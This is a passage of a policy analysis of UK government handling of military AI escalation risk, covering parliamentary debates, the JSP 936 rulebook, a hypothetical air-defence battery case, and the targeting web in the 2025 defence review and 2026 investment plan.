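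Drone Wars also complained that Britain held its discussions about military AI with "likeminded nations" and had "clearly made no effort" to engage with countries that disagreed. This criticism is the most relevant to escalation, because agreements to prevent misunderstandings are most useful between rivals. "No effort" is an exaggeration, since Britain takes part in UN talks on autonomous weapons alongside Russia and China, and the ministry said it was encouraging other nuclear states to match its pledge. But the ministry's response contains no example of a conversation with a potential adversary about escalation, although the ministry had promised in the 2022 strategy to seek talks with such countries.

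The group also found a contradiction over Gaza. The ministry had written that it was working with allies to ensure that illegal, unsafe or unethical uses of military AI were "identified, attributed and held to account". Israel, which the ministry named as a partner, was reportedly using machine learning to choose targets, and Britain was supporting its war effort. The ministry's wording supports the comparison, because it made no exception for partners. This could matter in a crisis, because rivals who think Britain condemns only its adversaries' use of AI have less reason to believe a British account of who caused an incident.

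Drone Wars criticised the response but did not comment on its answers about escalation or nuclear command. Like most of the peers in April, the group focused on a treaty, the definition of autonomous weapons and the danger to civilians.

### Labour in office

Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, who replied for Labour in the April debate, did not mention escalation either. She wanted human decisions to remain at the core of every military action, and asked whether ministers would consider an agreed framework if they would not adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. Most of her proposals were about procurement reform. She did not commit Labour, which took office eleven weeks later, to a different answer on conclusion 18.

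The House of Commons had meanwhile begun its own inquiry into AI in defence. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) explains that the general election interrupted the work and that the new committee decided to finish it. The inquiry was well placed to examine escalation, because its specialist adviser, Kenneth Payne, had described to the Lords how fear of an enemy's automated weapons could lead a commander to fire first, and one of its witnesses, James Black, had explained how hard it was for each side to guess what the other had delegated to machines. MPs also questioned the minister James Cartlidge, the official Paul Lincoln and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, whom the Lords had not publicly asked about escalation.

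However, the MPs had set themselves five questions about the ministry's priorities, British industry and cooperation with allies. They did not invite evidence on whether forces could use AI safely and accountably, particularly to deliver lethal force, because the Lords had already studied this in detail. It was sensible not to repeat a ten-month inquiry, but the Lords committee no longer existed, so this left nobody to ask whether the ministry had acted on the committee's report.

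Both committees found that the ministry's actions did not match its words, but they wanted nearly opposite remedies. The Lords had asked the ministry to show that it was being as safe and responsible as it claimed, while the Commons Defence Committee wanted it to become "more comfortable with risk-taking" and to develop systems faster. The ministry could do both by taking risks in trials and being careful about deployment. If it followed only the advice about speed, it would have less time to consider how a rival might react to a new weapon.

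Emma Lewell-Buck, the Labour MP who had led the work, presented the findings to the Commons on 13 January 2025. She said her committee had seen no sign that the new government was departing significantly from its predecessor's documents on defence AI, as Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025) records. Cartlidge, by then in opposition, urged the committee not to ignore ethics, but his reason was that "new definitions of autonomy" might limit Britain's military capabilities.

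Two Liberal Democrats brought up the Lords report, though nobody raised escalation. Richard Foord asked whether anyone would bring its findings together with those of the MPs. Helen Maguire asked when the government would set a timetable for including the ethical issues in its policy. Under the rules for such statements, MPs put their questions to the committee's representative, not a minister. Lewell-Buck told Maguire that it was "way above my pay grade" to answer for the government.

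On 30 June 2025, the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked whether the regulation of autonomous weapons was adequate. He cited the prediction in the government's new strategic defence review that Britain's competitors would ignore common ethical standards, and asked what "specific measures" ministers were taking to prevent harm in Britain and abroad. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, mentioned international humanitarian law three times in two short answers, according to Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He added that Britain was taking part in international dialogue on responsible AI, lethal autonomy and "related strategic challenges".

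Campbell-Savours had not named escalation, so Pollard was not strictly avoiding the subject. The phrase "related strategic challenges" probably includes it, as "crucial AI-related strategic risks" probably did in the Conservative government's response of February 2024. The ministry did not explain what the risks were in either case. Pollard also did not name a specific measure, although Campbell-Savours had asked for one.

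The Archbishop of Canterbury opened a much broader Lords debate, on AI and human relationships, on 5 June 2026. Baroness Helic, a Conservative, asked whether the government supported international efforts to regulate or prohibit fully autonomous weapons, and what leadership Britain was providing. According to Langford (2026), she warned that such weapons might be as significant as nuclear arms while being far cheaper and easier to obtain. Lord Craig of Radley, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, said that jet engines had compressed geography and that AI "compresses decision-making". He thought AI might determine who could decide best and fastest. Witnesses had told the Lords inquiry something similar about speed, but Lord Craig did not discuss escalation, and he ended by predicting that mankind would make a success of AI.

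Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who replied for the government, said nothing about weapons, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. She promised to write to peers about points she had not covered. She was a minister for business and technology, and most of the speeches had been about children, jobs and chatbots, so there was little reason to expect an answer on defence. Lord Clement-Jones, closing for the Liberal Democrats, did not ask about weapons, but he recalled a principle from his 2018 committee that AI should never have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

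On 7 July, a retired senior officer asked the Attorney-General, the government's chief legal adviser, how it would protect service personnel as AI put more legal and moral pressure on them. The Attorney-General replied that Britain was working with allies on "appropriate guidelines and, if necessary, conventions", according to Hansard's *Military Conflicts* (2026). The Attorney-General was a little more open to new international law than the Earl of Minto had been in 2024, but was speaking about military AI in general and did not commit the government to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

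Another peer then asked whether NATO allies were agreeing what "imminent" means in an age of autonomous systems and cyber-attacks, since the law allows a state to act in self-defence against an imminent attack. If the allies decided that faster weapons made a threat imminent sooner, a ship's captain could lawfully fire earlier. That might save the ship from a real attack, but it would also give both sides more reason to fire first in a false alarm. The Attorney-General said that officials and politicians discussed the question "day in, day out", but he did not report any conclusion.

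The change of government has therefore changed little in what ministers say about escalation. Conservative and Labour ministers have both relied on humanitarian law and unspecified international talks, and Labour has kept the nuclear pledge. In these exchanges, nobody asked Labour ministers directly whether British autonomous weapons could start or widen a war by mistake, so it is harder to say that they have avoided the question.

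### The Armed Forces Bill

Parliament passes an Armed Forces Bill about every five years to renew the law governing the armed forces. Peers used an earlier one to debate autonomous weapons. One peer, in a speech carried in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill*, was troubled that the government seemed to be retreating from an assurance that British weapons would "always be under human control".

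The latest bill had its second reading in the Commons in January 2026. Its only clause about drones, listed in the UK Government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026* (2026), covers "interference with uncrewed devices" and comes under a heading about preventing their use. The ministry's response to conclusion 18 had also dealt mainly with protecting Britain from other people's drones. In April the Conservative MP David Reed proposed a new clause to make the forces' own drones easier to use, rather than limit how commanders deploy them. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Part 16E* (2026), it would have let an authorised person approve flights for routine testing, evaluation and training.

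By 23 July, peers had put down amendments to UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) on subjects including military housing, sentencing, paternity leave and the European Convention on Human Rights, but none on AI or autonomous weapons. The word "escalation" appears once in the amendments, in a proposal to train service police to recognise stalkers' behaviour. Baroness Goldie and the Earl of Minto, who had answered for the previous government on nuclear weapons and AI, put their names to many of the amendments. Lord Craig's amendment was about immigration fees for service families.

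The bill is mostly about discipline and welfare, so peers may have thought it the wrong place for a debate on weapons. But members of the Lords often propose an amendment only to get an explanation from a minister, then withdraw it. A peer could have proposed requiring the ministry to report each year on how it assesses the risk of escalation before deploying autonomous weapons. A minister would then have had to explain why such a report was unnecessary.

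## The ministry's rules for AI and its drive for faster targeting

In April 2024 the Earl of Minto promised peers detailed rules on military AI. The Ministry of Defence published them that November, after the change of government, as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rulebook for the whole ministry and all the armed forces. JSP 936 has more than 200 numbered paragraphs, none of which contains the word "escalation". Seven months after its publication, the government accepted a defence review that called for the armed forces to decide and strike much faster.

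### What JSP 936 requires

The published part is a directive in which "must" marks a requirement for staff and "should" a strong recommendation. It applies to every defence project that includes AI, in any field, so as written it covers nuclear command. But the covering note describes the rules as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools for applying them did not exist yet. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk.

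Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army or the Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The organisation's board must send the Second Permanent Secretary, the ministry's second most senior official, a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Project leaders must tell the senior officer about any medium- or high-risk AI. Large or ethically sensitive projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check, though neither is compulsory. By 2025 every major organisation had appointed its senior officer, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

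The level of risk determines who approves a project.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

Teams combine likelihood and impact into one rating, and they rate the risk that remains when safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is ordinary practice in risk management, but it could allow someone fairly junior to approve a dangerous weapon. For example, a team might decide that wrongly shooting down a foreign aircraft would be catastrophic, then count an operator who can cancel the shot as a safeguard. The remaining risk may then be rated moderate, and no minister would have to see the project. That rating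 depends on the assumption that the operator would spot the mistake in time. The ministry does single out AI in weapons for "special attention", and the riskiest cases must go to its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit.

A team must repeat the ethical assessment if a material change in a system's scope or outputs suggests a different level of risk. After retraining, testers must check old behaviour as well as new, because a model can lose earlier abilities when it learns new ones. If people start using a system in a new setting, the ministry must reassess how they control it and who is accountable. A system that behaves outside acceptable limits must come out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The Committee had asked for a threshold for a new Article 36 review, but the directive does not set one.

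In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence also gave its own engineers a working description of autonomy, something it had refused to give the Committee nine months earlier. Under this description, an autonomous system can choose between courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control". The description covers all such systems, not just weapons, but excludes machines that only follow a program, so Phalanx would probably fall outside it.

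Teams rate risks using a method set out in Part 2. The public could not read Part 2 in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying an ethics tool that the ministry's research laboratory helped create. Part 2 may contain a question about escalation. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examined the practical difficulties of applying the published part.

### An air-defence battery goes through the process

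JSP 936 does not contain the words "miscalculation" or "strategic effect" either, but some of its requirements might still lead a careful team to think about escalation. A hypothetical case can test whether they would.

The Army buys a missile battery whose AI identifies aircraft, ranks them by threat and, in automatic mode, fires. It first protects a base in southern England. Two years later the government sends it to a NATO ally, where it stands 20 kilometres from the border of a nuclear-armed rival. One night a surveillance aircraft with five people on board strays over the border, and the battery shoots it down.

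| Step | What the rules ask for | Would anyone consider escalation? |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | Legal advice and an ethical risk assessment | Only if someone thinks of listing war among the possible harms |
| People affected | A list of everyone the system could affect, including its targets | The aircraft's crew would be on it, but perhaps not their government's reaction |
| Failure analysis | How the AI could fail, and how a failure could spread to connected systems | For malfunctions only |
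| Risk analysis | The predictable behaviour of whatever the AI interacts with | Yes, if the team looks beyond the aircraft to the state that sent it |
| Testing | Proof that the battery works in its approved conditions and is safe outside them | Only if testers include aircraft that stray by mistake |
| Entry into service | Possibly an assessment of how the AI affects rules of engagement | This is the likeliest point |
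| Move to the border | A fresh look at human control and accountability | Not necessarily |

The assessment at entry into service is the most promising because commanders take account of politics in the rules of engagement. However, the Ministry of Defence wrote only that such an assessment "may" be necessary. The battery also entered service in southern England, where it was unlikely to meet a rival's aircraft.

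Moving the battery created the danger. The rules require a new ethical assessment only if a system's scope or outputs change, and the battery still does the same job with the same software. Its approved operating conditions probably cover weather, terrain and types of aircraft, which might be much the same at both sites. The important difference is whose aircraft fly past, and an engineer could reasonably think that this was somebody else's concern. But the rules already allow teams to limit a system by place, time or function, and switching off automatic mode near a border would have saved the aircraft.

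Under JSP 936, Britain might also be unable to explain to the rival why the battery fired. The ministry accepts in the directive that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, and relies on thorough testing to show that the system performs well overall. That is sensible for most purposes, but evidence that the battery is almost always right would do little to reassure a government that suspects a deliberate attack.

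In the ministry's defence, JSP 936 and the 2022 principles are mainly for people who build, buy and run systems, not for those who judge how a foreign government will react. But a software team could require whoever moves the battery to take advice before using automatic mode.

Under the directive, a team replacing human decision-making with AI may argue that the risk is no greater than before. The Army could test that claim for this battery by putting a human crew and the AI through the same simulated border incidents and counting how often each shot down an aircraft that was only lost. That would turn the Committee's loosely worded conclusion 18 into something the ministry could measure.

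The rules are better suited to AI that gives advice. Any document or image that AI helped to produce must be labelled as such. This partly addresses the worry that leaders in a crisis might not know that AI had shaped their intelligence. Teams should also identify other sources of information for operators who receive AI advice, and have an expert check any output that supports an important or risky decision. All of these measures would help to catch a false report, but the expert check takes time.

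### The 2025 review and the targeting web

The government published the Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) in June of that year. Three people from outside the ministry led the review: former NATO secretary general Lord Robertson, General Sir Richard Barrons and Russia specialist Fiona Hill. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. The reviewers described modern war as a contest between networks, "with military systems making decisions at machine-speed", and wanted a shift towards AI and autonomy to be an immediate priority for Britain's conventional forces.

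The reviewers' main digital project was a "targeting web" that would connect sensors, the people and systems that decide, and weapons. In their example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a target, and then an F-35 aircraft, a drone or a cyber-attack disables it. At present, a ship that finds a target may have no quick way to alert the aircraft best placed to strike it. The reviewers wanted the web in 2027, and ministers promised more than £1 billion for it. The UK Defence Journal reported that John Healey, then Defence Secretary, said it would let the forces "act at speeds never seen before". The review itself sets no speed goal in seconds or minutes.

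The reviewers took escalation more seriously than the ministry had in JSP 936. They warned that technology creates new paths to escalation, for example in cyberspace and space, and that Russia was deliberately blurring the lines between nuclear, conventional and lesser threats. They recommended that senior leaders and officials across government learn about escalation risks and practise handling them in wargames. They also wanted NATO and British exercises to include escalation with nuclear-armed states. If the government does this, future ministers should be better prepared for a crisis than the evidence to the Committee suggested they might be.

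But the reviewers did not apply these warnings to the targeting web when they introduced it. They wrote that its "very existence contributes to deterrence". Their broader aim was "escalation dominance", which they defined as the ability to detect and attribute attacks, choose when and how to respond, sustain the response and escalate again if necessary. Attribution is often the slow part, and a web that found a target within seconds might still not reveal who had sent it.

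The reviewers also recommended that the ministry judge its newly integrated forces every year by improvements in several areas, including "speed of decision-making", but they proposed no measure of whether the faster decisions were right.

### How far it had got by late 2026

Ministers had promised a detailed spending plan for autumn 2025, but the Ministry of Defence did not publish *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) until 30 June 2026. The plan gave the targeting web more money and a longer timetable.

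| | 2025 review | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting web, cost | More than £1 billion | £1.8 billion over four years |
| Targeting web, date | "in 2027" | Full operating capability between 2030 and 2035 |
| Supporting networks | No separate sum | £5.5 billion over four years |
| Secret Cloud, which the web needs | First usable version in 2026 | First usable version later in 2026 |

The ministry plans to spend at least another £17 billion on the web and its supporting networks from 2030 to 2035. The later date for full capability does not necessarily mean a delay, because the reviewers may have meant only a first working version by 2027. The Secret Cloud has a longer history, since the ministry promised in the 2022 strategy to provide cloud computing for Secret material by the end of that year.

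Parts of the web already exist. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the UK Commando Force tested a first version in Norway, and that hundreds of soldiers took part in a May 2026 exercise that used the web with Asgard, the Army's AI targeting project. An air vice-marshal told the magazine Janes in March to expect an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year.

The Ministry of Defence is also paying for an AI system called NEXUS, which will help commanders make air-defence decisions. A battery like the imagined one might one day take its orders through such a system. Another £100 million over four years goes to a taskforce for rapid AI delivery (RAID), which reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. It will work in bursts of six to nine months on automated planning, drone swarms, intelligence analysis and operations where an enemy is jamming signals. The ministry has given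 it special "permissions and operating freedoms", but does not explain in the plan's chapter on AI whether these relax any part of JSP 936. It does not mention escalation in that chapter or in the one on the targeting web.

The 2022 documents are out of date but still have no clear replacement. The ministry had meant to refresh the strategy after two years. Its policy statement on ethics, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, was still on the UK Ministry of Defence page in March 2026, labelled as a publication of Boris Johnson's government. The ministry promised in the investment plan to produce a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and clear policies on dependable and responsible AI, but it does not appear to have published the new approach by early December. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, so the ministry has an opportunity to add escalation to both JSP 936 and the new approach.

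Outside critics have called for stronger safeguards more generally. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) observed in October that Andy Burnham's new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argued that secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards raised concerns about human control.

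### Who gets the time that the web saves

A faster network could give people more time to think before they decide to strike. In the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, the Defence Secretary described the benefit to MPs as "cutting the time from decision to strike", which is time saved after somebody has decided.

Suppose a mobile missile launcher will stay in one place for 20 minutes. The other figures in this example are made up. Without the web, British forces need ten minutes to find and identify the launcher and eight to get a weapon to it, which leaves a commander two minutes to decide. With the web, those steps take three and four minutes, which leaves 13. The commander could use the extra 11 minutes to check the target, consult a lawyer or telephone London.

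The commander may not keep the extra minutes for long. The time available for a decision is the time the target stays put, minus the time the forces need for everything else, and Britain controls only how long its own forces take. If the enemy learns to move its launchers after ten minutes, the commander has three minutes again. The ministry may also choose to use the saved time to act sooner instead of giving the commander longer to decide. The Ministry of Defence's reviewers wanted decisions "made and implemented much faster", which would shorten both the time to decide and the time to carry out the decision.

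The case for speed is strong in a war that has already begun. Russian launchers that fire and move before they can be hit will fire again, and the war in Ukraine has shown how much depends on finding targets quickly. Speed can also help prevent a war. A government planning an invasion may reconsider if it expects to lose its launchers and headquarters in the first hours. A web with many sensors and weapons is harder to disable than a single headquarters, so British leaders might feel less pressure to strike before an enemy does.

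Deterrence influences people who are deciding whether to attack, but it does little to prevent accidental or inadvertent escalation. Faster targeting leaves less time to discover a mistake, and the targeting web could spread an error by passing one false identification to every weapon in range. A rival that fears the web may also attack its satellites and data links early in a crisis. If Britain or its allies used the same satellites for nuclear warning, they might badly misread that attack.

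Nobody has good figures for how these effects compare. RAND's wargame was exploratory, and the reviewers gave no testable evidence for their claim about deterrence. Which effect matters more probably depends on the situation. Against an invasion already under way, hesitation is likely to do more harm than haste. In peacetime or in a crisis short of war, most contacts with a rival's forces are not the start of an attack, so a few more minutes to decide would often be more useful than a quicker strike.

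The ministry could therefore build the web for speed and still slow it down outside wartime. It might, for instance, require a second officer to check the original sensor data before the web assigns a weapon to anything belonging to a nuclear-armed state. Ministers could lift that rule when war begins. A ship or battery defending itself against an incoming missile would need an exemption. The yearly assessment of decision speed could also include how often commanders in exercises recognised a false alarm before they fired.
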